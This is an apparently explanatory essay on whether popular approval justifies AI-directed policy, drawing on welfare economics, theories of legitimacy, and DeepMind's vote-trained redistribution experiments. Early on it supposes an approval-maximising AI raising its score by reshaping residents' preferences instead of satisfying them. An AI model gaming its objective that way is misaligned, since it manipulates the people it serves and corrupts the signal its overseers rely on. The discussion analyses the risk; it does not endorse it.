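# Can a Society's Stated Preferences Justify Policy Directed by AI? Preference Satisfaction, Paternalism and Adaptive Preferences

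## The question and the two ways approval might justify a policy

AI-directed policy means public rules or allocations that an AI system designs, selects or continuously adjusts towards an objective. The objective might be shorter journeys or lower unemployment. It might also be the approval of the people living under the rules, measured by what they say they want, would accept or would vote for. This report asks whether that approval justifies the policy. The question belongs to moral and political philosophy and to welfare economics, which evaluates policies by how well off they leave people. Philosophers were debating what people want, what is good for them and who may rule them long before AI existed.

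### A city that votes for approval

Imagine a city whose residents vote to hand three matters to an AI system: transport prices, working-time rules and cash payments to households. Every year the city asks all adult residents whether they approve of how these matters are run. Under the charter, the system's only objective is to adjust prices, rules and payments to maximize the share who say yes. Approval is 55% in the first survey and 80% five years later. Suppose that the answers are counted honestly and that nobody moves in or out, so the extra 25 points come from people who changed their answer.

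Perhaps life improved in ways people already wanted in the first year. Buses are cheap when people need them, shifts come with more notice, and fewer households run out of money before the end of the month.

Or perhaps people came to expect less. Suppose the system made evening buses too expensive for most residents in the first year, and the complaints faded as residents stopped planning evenings across town. The evening service is still just as bad, but it no longer lowers approval because hardly anyone still minds. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a preference formed in response to what is, or seems, available.

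The system could also have changed what people want, even without a plan to do so. It keeps adjustments that are followed by higher approval, and an adjustment can raise approval by changing residents' preferences as well as by satisfying them. Suppose a series of rules favouring long shifts and long weekends has led residents to care a great deal about long weekends, which are cheap to supply, and much less about the evening classes they used to attend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences lists habit formation, social imitation and the effect of production patterns on consumption among the influences that researchers have used to explain changes in preference. A working-time rule could act through any of them.

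The survey result is 80% in each case. All of these explanations could hold at once in one city, or for one resident.

### What people want

A stated preference is what a person says they want, for example in a survey answer or a vote. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's choices. In the simplest version, a person who picks X from a set of options that also contains Y reveals that they rank X at least as high as Y.

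A nurse might tell the survey that she wants more evening buses but take a taxi home every night. The taxi rides may not show what she really wants, because choices also depend on beliefs, and she may not know that there is a bus at nine. Survey answers can be unreliable too, since people adjust them for the sake of privacy or status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* notes that economists tend to distrust what people say they would pay for something and to infer it from markets instead. Inferring preferences from choices is especially difficult in the city, because a choice reveals a preference only among the options on offer, and the system sets the prices that determine those options.

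An informed preference is what a person would want with full relevant information and sound reasoning. The philosopher Richard Arneson's definition, quoted in the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, also requires a calm mood. If the nurse states a preference for a cap on working hours without knowing that it will shrink her pension, her informed preference may be against the cap. There is no easy way to infer what a person would want under ideal conditions from what she wants now and how she lives.

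Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a choice, a value or a way of life. A person can want something without endorsing it, as when a smoker lights a cigarette while wishing she had quit. A yes in the yearly survey may express endorsement or indifference.

### The welfare argument

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in material conditions, the fulfilment of a person's wishes, or a state of mind such as happiness. Economists once favoured pleasure or happiness, but most now measure welfare by preference satisfaction. A person's preference is satisfied when the world is as they want it to be, whether or not they notice or feel pleased. If the nurse wants the river upstream to be free of sewage, her preference is satisfied once it is, even if she never hears of it.

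One way to justify the city's policy goes through welfare:

1. The policy gives people what they want.
2. Getting what they want is good for them.
3. Public policy should do people good.

So there is a justification for the policy.

Approval is evidence for the first of these premises, but it is not part of any of them. The evidence is imperfect, because the nurse may have the clean river she wants and still answer no, or may answer yes out of habit while getting little of what she wants.

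The premise that people benefit from getting what they want has two readings. On the stronger reading, welfare consists in preference satisfaction. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends this view for informed preferences. On the weaker reading, preferences are only evidence of welfare, and are reliable evidence only where people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hausman and McPherson (2009) recommend this view to economists in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch argues that policy-makers may treat choices as such evidence only if people have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, are competent to evaluate what is good for them, and aim at their own well-being when they choose. Failing the last condition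 need not be a fault. In Hersch's example, a mildly hungry person does what she wants by giving her sandwich to a famished stranger, but she stays hungry.

The two readings lead to different conclusions about the city. If welfare consists in preference satisfaction, policy-makers can make people better off by changing what they want while leaving their conditions alone. The encyclopedia's *Philosophy of Economics* gives this as an objection to the theory. It is also a fair description of the city in which long weekends have displaced evening classes, and all the premises might be true there. On the evidential reading, a preference that the system itself produced needs a further check before it can be treated as a sign of what is good for the person who has it.

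Even a sound welfare argument shows only that a policy increases welfare. The policy may still be unfair or restrict people's freedom, and economists who judge policies by welfare can still think that other things matter.

### The authority argument

A government might satisfy people's preferences for a reason unconnected with their welfare. Since the people elect it, Hersch observes, one might think that it ought to enact their will, and that the way to do so is to satisfy as many of their preferences as possible. A thought of this kind lies behind another justification of the city's policy, which rests on the fact that the residents voted for the charter:

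1. People chose the arrangement that makes the policy.
2. An arrangement that people have chosen may rule them.

So this arrangement may rule them.

This argument would establish legitimacy, the moral right of a person or institution to make and enforce decisions for others. The sociologist Max Weber used the word differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, he considered a regime legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority. An approval survey measures something close to that belief, so a system that maximises approval comes close to maximising legitimacy in Weber's sense.

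Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argues that such belief cannot give a state the right to rule. If it could, a state could become legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects, or because they were stupid. Simmons defends a view derived from John Locke, on which a state gains the right to rule a person through its actual dealings with them, above all their consent. Consent can bind even if it is unwise, but not if the conditions made it unfree or uninformed.

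On this view, the rise in approval from 55% to 80% adds nothing to the city's authority argument, because the residents made their choice before the system had set any fares. A fall to 30% would not by itself undo that choice either. If the city votes again in the fifth year on whether to keep the charter, the system may by then have changed what the voters want, which raises the question of whether the second vote is as free as the first. The premise that "people" chose the arrangement is also incomplete, because some residents voted against it. Democratic theories try to address this by appealing to equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political authority describes one theory on which a democratic assembly has authority, within limits, because it treats every citizen as an equal in making law.

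### How either argument can succeed while the other fails

Suppose a software company installs the same system in a neighbouring town without asking anyone. Journeys get shorter, working hours suit people better, and the residents are better off by any measure they might use. The welfare argument succeeds, but the authority argument lacks its first premise because the residents did not choose the system.

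Now suppose a different town adopts a system after a free and well-informed vote. Fares then rise, the buses are no better, and most people end up a little worse off, so the welfare argument fails. But the residents chose the system, and if their choice can give it authority over them, they have to pay the new fares until they vote it out.

Simmons's comparison with a business fits the software company. A business may be efficient, generous and useful, and may treat its willing customers very well, without gaining a right to make anyone a customer and bill them. Providing people with benefits they didn't ask for doesn't give the provider a right to give them orders either.

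Joseph Raz's account of authority, which the encyclopedia's *Political Legitimacy* sets out, challenges so clean a separation because it doesn't rely on consent. On his account, a person normally has authority over others if following that person's directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than using their own judgment would. If a good enough system meets that test, the company's system might have some authority over the neighbouring town after all. But that authority would depend on how well its directives helped residents act on their reasons, which may differ from what they want or approve of. Simmons's reading of Locke also challenges the separation, because it makes the authority that consent can give depend partly on the quality of the arrangement. On this reading, nobody can bind themselves by consent to an immoral arrangement, or to one that leaves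 them worse off than they would be with no state at all. A mediocre bus system is nowhere near that limit, but a disastrous one could undermine the argument that consent gives it authority.

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good. It becomes possible once a policy can do people good without their agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* includes a strict condition on motive, that whoever interferes does so only because they believe it will promote the other person's welfare, interests or values. If the city's system caps working hours because caps poll well, it is not paternalistic by that standard, even though the cap interferes with people who would like to work longer. A council that imposed the same cap to stop residents from ruining their health would be acting paternalistically towards those who had not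 agreed to it. If preference satisfaction and welfare were the same thing, and choices always revealed preferences, steering a person away from what they choose could never make them better off, and the question of when paternalism is justified would not arise. *Philosophy of Economics* counts this among the reasons that equating the two appeals to economists, most of whom strongly oppose paternalism.

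### "Would accept", "accepts once it is in place" and "voted for"

People confuse these phrases, and a real case helps to distinguish them. From January to July 2006, Stockholm tried out a congestion charge on cars crossing the city's inner boundary. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, the small Green party had forced the trial through as a condition of supporting the national government, despite public opposition and the mayor's promise not to introduce charges. In a poll just before the trial began, 43% of the city's voters supported the charge. The city held a referendum seven weeks after the trial ended, and 53% voted in favour, as the Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) reports. The charge became permanent in August 2007.

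In December 2005, a planner could have correctly predicted that Stockholmers would accept the congestion charge once they had seen it work. But most of them did not support it at the time, and correctly predicting that people will agree to something does not mean they have agreed to it. Philosophers also use "would accept" to describe what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as full information. They call this hypothetical consent, and it does not involve predicting what people will actually accept.

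By the summer of 2006, many residents had come to accept a congestion charge that had been introduced without asking them. Congestion had fallen a great deal, but Hess and Borjesson (2016) found that the rise in support after such charges are introduced seems to come from a tendency to support whatever the current situation is. Neither a change in underlying attitudes nor a difference between the self-interest people anticipated and what they experienced was the main cause. If that is right, approval of a policy that works can rise mainly for reasons other than its benefits.

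Only in the referendum did the people of Stockholm choose the charge, and it is this kind of act that the authority argument needs.

Residents of the invented city first voted on the charter, but not on any particular fare, rule or payment. The 80% who approve in the fifth year are therefore accepting measures that are already in place and that they never voted on. Before each adjustment, the system forecasts what residents would accept by estimating what share will approve afterwards. However a resident voted on the charter, they may give the opposite answer in the fifth year.

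## An AI system trained to win votes: the redistribution experiments

The system in the invented city has one objective, the approval of the people living under its rules. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have built a small version of such a system. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to divide money among the players of an online game in whatever way would win the most votes. New players then tried the network's rule and a rival rule, with real money at stake, and voted for the one they preferred.

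### The investment game

Four people play together, and each gets an endowment of coins at the start of every round. One randomly chosen player, whom the researchers call the head player, always gets 10. The other three, the tail players, all get the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. Everyone then chooses privately how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines how it is divided among the four players.

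If the rule splits the fund equally, each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins, or 0.4 for each of the four players. The contributor loses 0.6 of a coin and the other three gain 1.2 between them. The group does best if everyone contributes all their coins, but each player does better by keeping their own and taking a share of everyone else's. When real people played under an equal split, their contributions fell over the ten rounds.

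The researchers took three rival rules from positions in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule splits the money equally. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution, so nobody gains from what others contribute. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, on the principle that people are accountable for what they do but not for the advantages they start with.

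Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4. The head player puts in 5 coins, Ana all 4 of hers, Ben 2 and Cal none. The fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6. Under the liberal egalitarian rule the fractions are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2, so Ana gets half of the fund and the head player and Ben get a quarter each. The last three columns show how many coins each player has at the end of the round, including those they kept.

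| Player | Endowment | Puts in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 5 | 9.4 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Cal | 4 | 0 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With the equal split, Cal ends up with nearly twice as much as Ana, who gave everything. The libertarian rule ends free riding but leaves the head player with twice as much as Ana, although both contributed generously. The liberal egalitarian rule treats Ana well, but the head player starts with 10 coins, finishes with 9.4, and would have done better by contributing nothing. This weak incentive hurts the tail players too, because the head player has the most to contribute. In the real games with unequal endowments, tail players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, while the head player's contributions stayed flat.

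### Training on simulated votes

Training the network on live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers built simulated players first. They collected about 4,000 sets of data from pilot games and trained other neural networks to predict how many coins a person would put in next, given the game so far.

The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much the fund had paid them relative to their endowment. For each rule, the researchers divided a player's payout by their endowment in every round and added up the results over ten rounds. Calling these totals $r_A$ and $r_B$, they set the probability of a vote for rule A over rule B at

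$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If both rules pay Ana the same total, the probability that she votes for rule A is 50%. If rule A pays her 4 coins more than rule B over the ten rounds, which is one full endowment, the probability rises to about 80%. The head player would need 10 extra coins to reach the same probability. In this model, an extra coin therefore raises a poor player's support more than a rich player's, and the unequal games have three poor players for every rich one.

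The network that designed the rule received each player's endowment and contribution for the current round and set each player's share of the fund. It had no memory of earlier rounds. To find a strong opponent for it, the researchers ran a tournament in which simulated voters chose between many mixtures of the three rival rules, and the pure liberal egalitarian rule won. They then trained the network by reinforcement learning, a method that repeatedly adjusts a system to raise its score. The score was the number of simulated votes the network's rule won against the liberal egalitarian one. Each adjustment used 2,048 votes, and after 10,000 adjustments the researchers froze the rule and tested it on people.

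### The elections

Each group of new players began with ten practice rounds under the equal split. They then played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival rule, in an order that varied between groups. Afterward, they voted on which of the two to use in a short final game that also paid money.

| Rival | Share of votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
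| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

All these leads are too large to be due to chance. The closest contest was with the liberal egalitarian rule, where the result depended on how unequal the players were. With equal endowments, the trained rule won 64.5% of the votes. In the two most unequal conditions, where tail players had 2 or 4 coins, it won 47.4%, which is not reliably different from an even split. The preprint, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues' *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports that the trained rule won 51.8% of the votes when tail players had 4 coins and 43.5% when they had 2, so it may well have been the less popular rule where inequality was greatest.

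The preprint also reports that the simulated voters gave the trained rule between 51.0% and 51.9% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule in every condition, while its real share ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. The simulation was good enough to produce a rule that won overall, but it predicted poorly how support would vary with inequality. Similarly, a forecast of approval in the invented city could be accurate for the whole city but badly wrong about its poorest district.

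The trained rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, since it pays people according to the fraction of their endowment that they contribute. It differs mainly in returning almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. If Cal had contributed one of his four coins in the round above, the liberal egalitarian rule would have paid him 2.1 coins and the trained rule almost nothing. Koster and colleagues conclude that people facing this kind of dilemma like rules that penalise free riders, and point out that the rule's combination of features doesn't belong to any one philosophy of distributive justice.

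The researchers also tried replacing the imitations of people with simulated players who simply tried to maximise their own earnings. As one might expect of a system that needs votes, the resulting rule took from the single rich "head" player and paid out mainly to the three poor "tail" players when endowments were unequal. Real head players soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and tail players lost out too. The majority needed the head player's money, and the head player was free to withhold it. That probably explains much of the original rule's moderation. A vote-seeking system would have less reason to be moderate towards a minority with nothing to withhold.

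To compare the network with human referees, Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The referees divided the fund in games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. They gave too little to tail players who had contributed most of what they had, and were more reluctant than the network to give the head player a low payout. The referees had far less practice than the network, but they could take earlier rounds into account and the network could not. The researchers delayed the network's decisions so that players would not favour it for being faster.

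### What the votes measured

Players saw the two rules as "referee A" and "referee B", each with its own colour and symbol. Nobody told them who or what had designed either rule, and they had to learn how each worked by playing under it. The players were crowdworkers in the United Kingdom and the United States, who earned up to £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes.

A lottery, rather than a majority, decided which rule governed the final game. Each vote counted as one ticket, so a rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance of being chosen. Players therefore had no reason to vote tactically, which makes their votes a more accurate record of their preferences. In a questionnaire after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was which referee they thought would leave them individually better off. Answers about fairness and the group as a whole also predicted votes, but less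 strongly.

These votes are unusually good evidence for the welfare argument. They largely meet Hersch's conditions for treating choices as evidence of well-being, because the players had just experienced both alternatives, could see what each had paid them, and voted mostly for their own benefit. Few voters in a real referendum meet these conditions as well. However, the benefit was a few pounds, and nobody had to plan a working week or raise children under the rule they chose.

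Players also chose between the trained rule and only one rival in each vote, so those who chose the trained rule might have preferred some third rule to both. The researchers chose the rivals, just as the person who drafts a referendum question chooses what voters can approve.

The experiments offer much less support for the authority argument. The city's residents voted on whether an AI system should set their fares and working hours, but the players never faced that choice because they didn't know an AI system was involved. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players who knew which referees were human might have preferred them for that reason alone. So the 62.4% result shows that players preferred the network's way of dividing money to the referees' way, but not whether they would have given the network the job.

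### After the first demonstration

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this field, describes the main alternative to training on votes, in which researchers choose the objective themselves. In one such project, the AI Economist, a system set taxes for simulated workers who gathered materials and built houses. Its objective was to maximize the product of total income and equality. The best tax schedule it found took more than 50% at every income level and up to 80% from people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that any real electorate would accept it, and they treat such results as a reason to measure what people prefer instead of assuming it.

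To design a good rule, the researchers need to know how people behave under good rules, but at the start they have data only on behaviour under worse ones. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by starting with a random rule and improving it in cycles. In each cycle, new groups of four played the same investment game twice under the current rule and voted for the game they preferred. Because the rule was the same both times, the two games differed only in how people played. The researchers trained simulated players on all the data so far, used them to improve the rule, and recruited new people to play under the improved version. This time they let the model learn from the data what people voted for, rather than assuming that votes depended on payouts.

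After seven cycles the rule had stopped improving. It closely resembled the rule from the original experiment but had needed only about a quarter as much data. The penalty for free riding emerged gradually. In one condition, a head player who contributed nothing while the others put in 2 of their 8 coins received about 17% of the fund after the fourth cycle and 6.1% after the seventh. In the final election the rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe it as more popular than strong human-designed rules, but that lead falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

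Balaguer and colleagues also tested how well simulated players from early cycles predicted real players in later ones, and the predictions got steadily worse. People contributed and voted differently once the rule had changed. Since every cycle used new people, this isn't evidence that anyone's preferences changed, but votes cast under last year's rules can still mislead a system that is choosing next year's. The remedy is to collect fresh data each time, which requires people to live under unfinished rules. In the invented city, for example, residents would pay random fares in the first year. This hardly matters in a game, but Balaguer and colleagues warn that the method suits only situations where it is safe.

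Players in these experiments had little reason to mislead the system, but Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people who know their behaviour will train a system may try to sway it. Everyone in the city knows that their behaviour trains the system, so residents who want cheaper buses could answer no to the yearly survey even when they are fairly content, and the system might cut fares in response.

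Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, later trained a network to maximise the total amount that players took home, without regard to votes. In their game, a planner hands out coins from a shared pool to four players, who decide how much to give back, and whatever they give back grows by 40%. The pool usually collapsed when the planner divided the coins equally. When the planner allocated coins in proportion to what each player had last given back, players who gave nothing got nothing from then on. The trained network shared more equally when the pool was large, and it excluded players who gave nothing back, but only for a few rounds at a time.

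The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. It allocates coins almost entirely in proportion to what people give back until the pool is nearly full, and then moves towards equal shares. In the last comparison between the two, an updated version of the network earned players more in total, but people who had played under the simple rule rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. A system choosing between the two rules would therefore have picked differently depending on whether it maximised earnings or approval.

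The reason for that preference is uncertain. Each group rated only the rule it had played under. Players under the simple rule got an explanation of how it worked, while the others learned only that the planner aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The simple rule also left players more equal. Either difference could have produced the higher ratings. If the explanation did, a government seeking approval might find it easier to explain a policy well than to improve it.

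Language models have since made it easy to simulate voters as well as rules. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, gave language models the biographies of invented American workers and had these simulated workers, rather than people, elect a planner to set their taxes each year. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off, an example of the tyranny of the majority. In a society of 100, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's policy. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) applies language models to participatory budgeting, which real cities use to let residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The models write the rules that turn votes into a list of funded projects, and the score for each rule depends on utility and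 fairness. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), a trained planner redistributes resources around a network of players to promote cooperation. These last two projects return to maximising objectives that the researchers choose, rather than human approval of the finished rule, which made the 2022 experiments distinctive.

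### Is a popular rule a democratic one?

Koster and colleagues named their method "Democratic AI". Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh object to the name in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*. They regard the work as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy. On the economist Joseph Schumpeter's account, voters choose leaders, who must then govern and make strategic decisions. The political scientist Robert Dahl emphasised the organisations through which different groups make themselves heard. In theories of deliberative democracy, citizens must exchange arguments and may change their minds as they do so. A system that collects preferences and calculates the winning policy leaves all of this out.

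The objection counts against inferring a right to rule from the players' preference for the trained rule. It does not cast doubt on the preference itself, and Sætra and colleagues do not dispute the quality of the research. The players had no representatives or parties, and could not propose a third rule or persuade one another before voting. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include much of the original team, largely agree. They call training on votes a limited version of democracy that overlooks deliberation, institutions and leadership, and they hope that language models will help people reach agreement by talking.

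In one early attempt at this, described in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), each participant tries three ways of producing a policy on an AI safety topic. In one, they join a discussion with four AI agents playing other people, and a fifth agent writes the policy. In another, a single AI system interviews them and writes the policy. Unlike the players of the investment game, they can give reasons. But the other participants in the discussion are simulated, so they cannot persuade fellow citizens or be persuaded by them.

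Koster and colleagues write that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'", in which AI systems make policy without human intervention. They present the method as a way to discover rules that people might like, and leave elected representatives to decide whether to adopt one. In the preprint they add that people should choose the rival rules and examine the winning one before anyone uses it. If a city council adopted such a rule, any authority behind it would come from the council and the voters who elected it. In the invented city, elected representatives no longer decide whether to adopt a new fare, so any authority the fare has must come from the residents' original vote on the charter.

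## Whether getting what one wants makes one better off

The welfare argument depends on the premise that residents of the invented city are better off when they get what they want. But they are judging fares, working hours and household payments, and some of what they want may do them no good. The premise is easier to believe for players of the investment game, who voted mostly for the rule they thought would pay them more.

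### Why friendship is good for people

The economist John Harsanyi defends a version of the constitutive view, on which welfare consists in satisfied preferences, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992). He disagrees with the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who thinks people want friends because they understand that friendship is good for them. Harsanyi thinks friendship is good for people because they want it. He argues that it would have no value in itself for solitary creatures that did not want company and could not enjoy it, even if they understood how useful a friend could be.

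Hausman and McPherson treat preferences only as evidence of welfare, and deny that wanting something can make it good for a person. On their evidential view, a system that maximises approval is pursuing a sign of welfare, and can raise approval without making anyone better off, just as holding a thermometer in your hand raises the reading without warming the room. On the constitutive view, the system is pursuing welfare directly, provided that residents approve when they get what they want.

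Policy-makers who take the evidential view have to know when preferences are good evidence, which seems to require a theory of welfare. Hausman's answer, as Hersch explains it, is that they can rely on platitudes, such as that illness makes a life worse and enjoyment makes it better. Platitudes settle only the obvious cases, where nobody needs to consult preferences, but policy-makers can use those cases to learn in what kinds of situation people choose well. They can then trust people's choices in similar situations that no platitude covers.

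Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures of welfare just as well, including life expectancy and surveys of life satisfaction. Suppose approval in the city rises to 80% while residents report being less satisfied with their lives. The evidential view gives no general reason to trust the approval figure over the reported satisfaction. More basically, Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that even people's self-interested preferences still have to be shown to be reliable enough as evidence of welfare.

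### Mistaken beliefs

The most familiar objection to the constitutive view is that people want things because of false beliefs. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which he believes is the best treatment. The best treatment is actually medicine A, and B is useless against his type of pneumonia, so giving Ron what he wants would leave him ill.

In an earlier essay, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi keeps the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them, and deals with such cases by separating "manifest" preferences, shown in behaviour, from "true" ones, which he later called "informed preferences". Ron's true preference is for A. Harsanyi's standard requires the greatest possible care in reasoning. He later added that informed preferences must be genuine, which rules out compulsions such as constant hand-washing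 and tastes that people talk themselves into because they are fashionable.

Harsanyi suggests two methods for discovering informed preferences. An observer can reason from a person's other preferences, as when Ron's wish to recover implies that he would want A. The observer can also look at what knowledgeable people value. If they value something that doesn't interest this person, it is reasonable to assume that the person would value it too with better information, unless something prevents him or her from benefiting. Using the second method, an observer can conclude that residents want something even though none of them has ever expressed a wish for it.

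Harsanyi also concedes in a note that nobody has direct access to the correct facts, so anyone working out another person's informed preferences has to rely on their own beliefs. Two observers with different beliefs will get different answers, and a person who works out their own informed preferences will get the preferences they already have.

An AI system that tries to serve informed preferences has to fill the gaps in residents' knowledge with its own beliefs. Suppose the system wrongly believes that a cap on working hours will leave pensions untouched, and a nurse opposes the cap in a survey. The system will conclude that she would want the cap if she were better informed, and it will treat her opposition as a sign of ignorance. Her answer could have corrected the system's mistake, but trying to serve informed preferences gives the system a reason to ignore it.

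Roberto Fumagalli, who defends the constitutive view in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, rejects Harsanyi's standard as too demanding. One problem is that a fully informed version of the nurse might be so unlike her that its wishes would have little to do with what is good for her. Fumagalli calls preferences that meet Harsanyi's standard "ideal", and uses "informed" for those that people can form from accurate information and considered judgment, even if some gaps and inconsistencies remain.

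He illustrates how to identify them with a rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another if they never choose the second when the first is available. Suppose the nurse supports a fare when the city describes it as an off-peak discount but opposes the same fare when it is described as a peak surcharge. We then can't use the rule to judge the fare, unless we can show that one of her answers rests on a mistake about what is on offer. This keeps the standard much closer to what people choose, but it leaves some questions unanswered. Fumagalli thinks people are rarely inconsistent enough to leave all of them unanswered.

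### Spite and distant strangers

A resident who knew all the facts could still want higher fares in a district whose inhabitants he hates. Harsanyi would not have society count preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are a person's true preferences. He argues that in utilitarian ethics people's obligations to one another rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice.

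This exclusion rests on moral grounds. Harsanyi can accept that the spiteful resident gains when his neighbours suffer, and needs to show only that the gain should not count. The exclusion therefore limits the premise that public policy should do people good, but not the premise that people benefit from getting what they want. Fumagalli notes that some philosophers resist building the exclusion into a theory of welfare because what is good for a person differs from what is morally good.

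"Laundering Preferences," a 1986 essay by the political theorist Robert Goodin, is about filtering preferences before adding them up. To filter survey answers this way, a system would have to know the reasons behind them. Suppose two residents answer no because they oppose payments to a poor district. One despises the people who live there, and the other thinks the city would help them more by spending the money on a clinic. Their answers are identical, so only a judgment about their motives could justify discarding only one.

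Other preferences are harmless but seem to have nothing to do with the welfare of the person who has them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. Parfit got what he wanted, but he finds it implausible that the recovery makes his life go better.

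The usual fix is to count only preferences about things that significantly affect a person's own life, including the welfare of family and close friends. Harsanyi considers this reasonable but perhaps unnecessary when measuring one person's welfare, because sensible people give little weight to remote matters anyway. But when adding up welfare across society, he would exclude all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about how other people fare.

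Counting only people's preferences about their own lives would discard much of what they express when they vote. A well-paid resident who approves of the system because it gives more money to poor households is well informed and means well, but her reason has nothing to do with her own welfare. If many residents approve for reasons like hers, the approval rate is weaker evidence of how well their own lives are going and may instead reflect what they think the city ought to do.

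### The drug that creates a craving

Parfit's best-known objection involves a preference that is well informed, harmless and entirely about a person's own life. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire, the injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but the desire will become very painful if you have to wait more than an hour for a dose. Parfit guarantees you a lifetime's supply, so you will never have to wait that long.

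Parfit imagines being offered a drug that you would crave every morning and always be given. If a person's welfare is the sum of their satisfied desires, with stronger desires counting for more, you should accept the offer, because satisfying the craving adds a large benefit each morning. Parfit expects that most people would not want to accept. Counting only informed desires doesn't avoid the problem, because you can know everything about the drug and still crave it.

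He fixes this by counting only "global" preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Most people prefer a life without the drug to a life of cravings that they always satisfy, so on this version the drug does them no good. Harsanyi reaches a similar result for ordinary addiction. If an addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, that decision is his informed preference, however strongly he wants the next dose. But an addict who decides after careful reflection to keep the habit has an informed preference for keeping it.

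Suppose the city's system withholds part of every household's payment until Monday, and residents come to want it badly every Sunday. The system then satisfies a strong desire every Monday, and residents who answer the survey that day may well say yes. To learn their global preferences, the city would have to ask them to compare whole ways of living, with and without the Monday payment. Even that would not be a complete safeguard, because global preferences can also be adaptive.

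The case is less puzzling on the evidential view. The drug produces the craving whether or not another dose would be good for the person taking it, so the craving is not evidence that another dose would be good.

All these repairs require judgments that survey answers do not contain, about which facts are relevant, which motives are malicious and which preferences concern a person's own life. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that such repairs show the limits of representing what people value as preferences, since the standards for correcting preferences have to come from outside them. Fumagalli accepts that working out informed preferences usually depends on value judgments, but replies that this is because welfare is itself a partly evaluative idea, so rival theories face contested cases too. This reply defends the theory of welfare well, but it gives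 less support to the argument from approval, which is appealing because it lets residents decide for themselves what is good for them. The more a system repairs their answers, the more of that decision passes to whoever designed the repairs.

### A platform that its own users would pay to lose

Even when people are well informed, self-interested and free of cravings, their choices can be a poor guide to the kind of society they want. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 students at American colleges.

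The researchers first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much users would need if all participating students at their university were deactivating too. Finally, they asked how much users would value having all participating students' accounts deactivated, including their own. Users could ask to be paid for this or pay to make it happen. Real money was at stake, and the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students. The figures below come from the 2023 draft of the study by Bursztyn and colleagues.

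| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average payment users needed to quit if the other participants were quitting | $40 | $36 |
| Average amount users would pay for all participants to quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users who would be better off if all participants quit | 64% | 48% |
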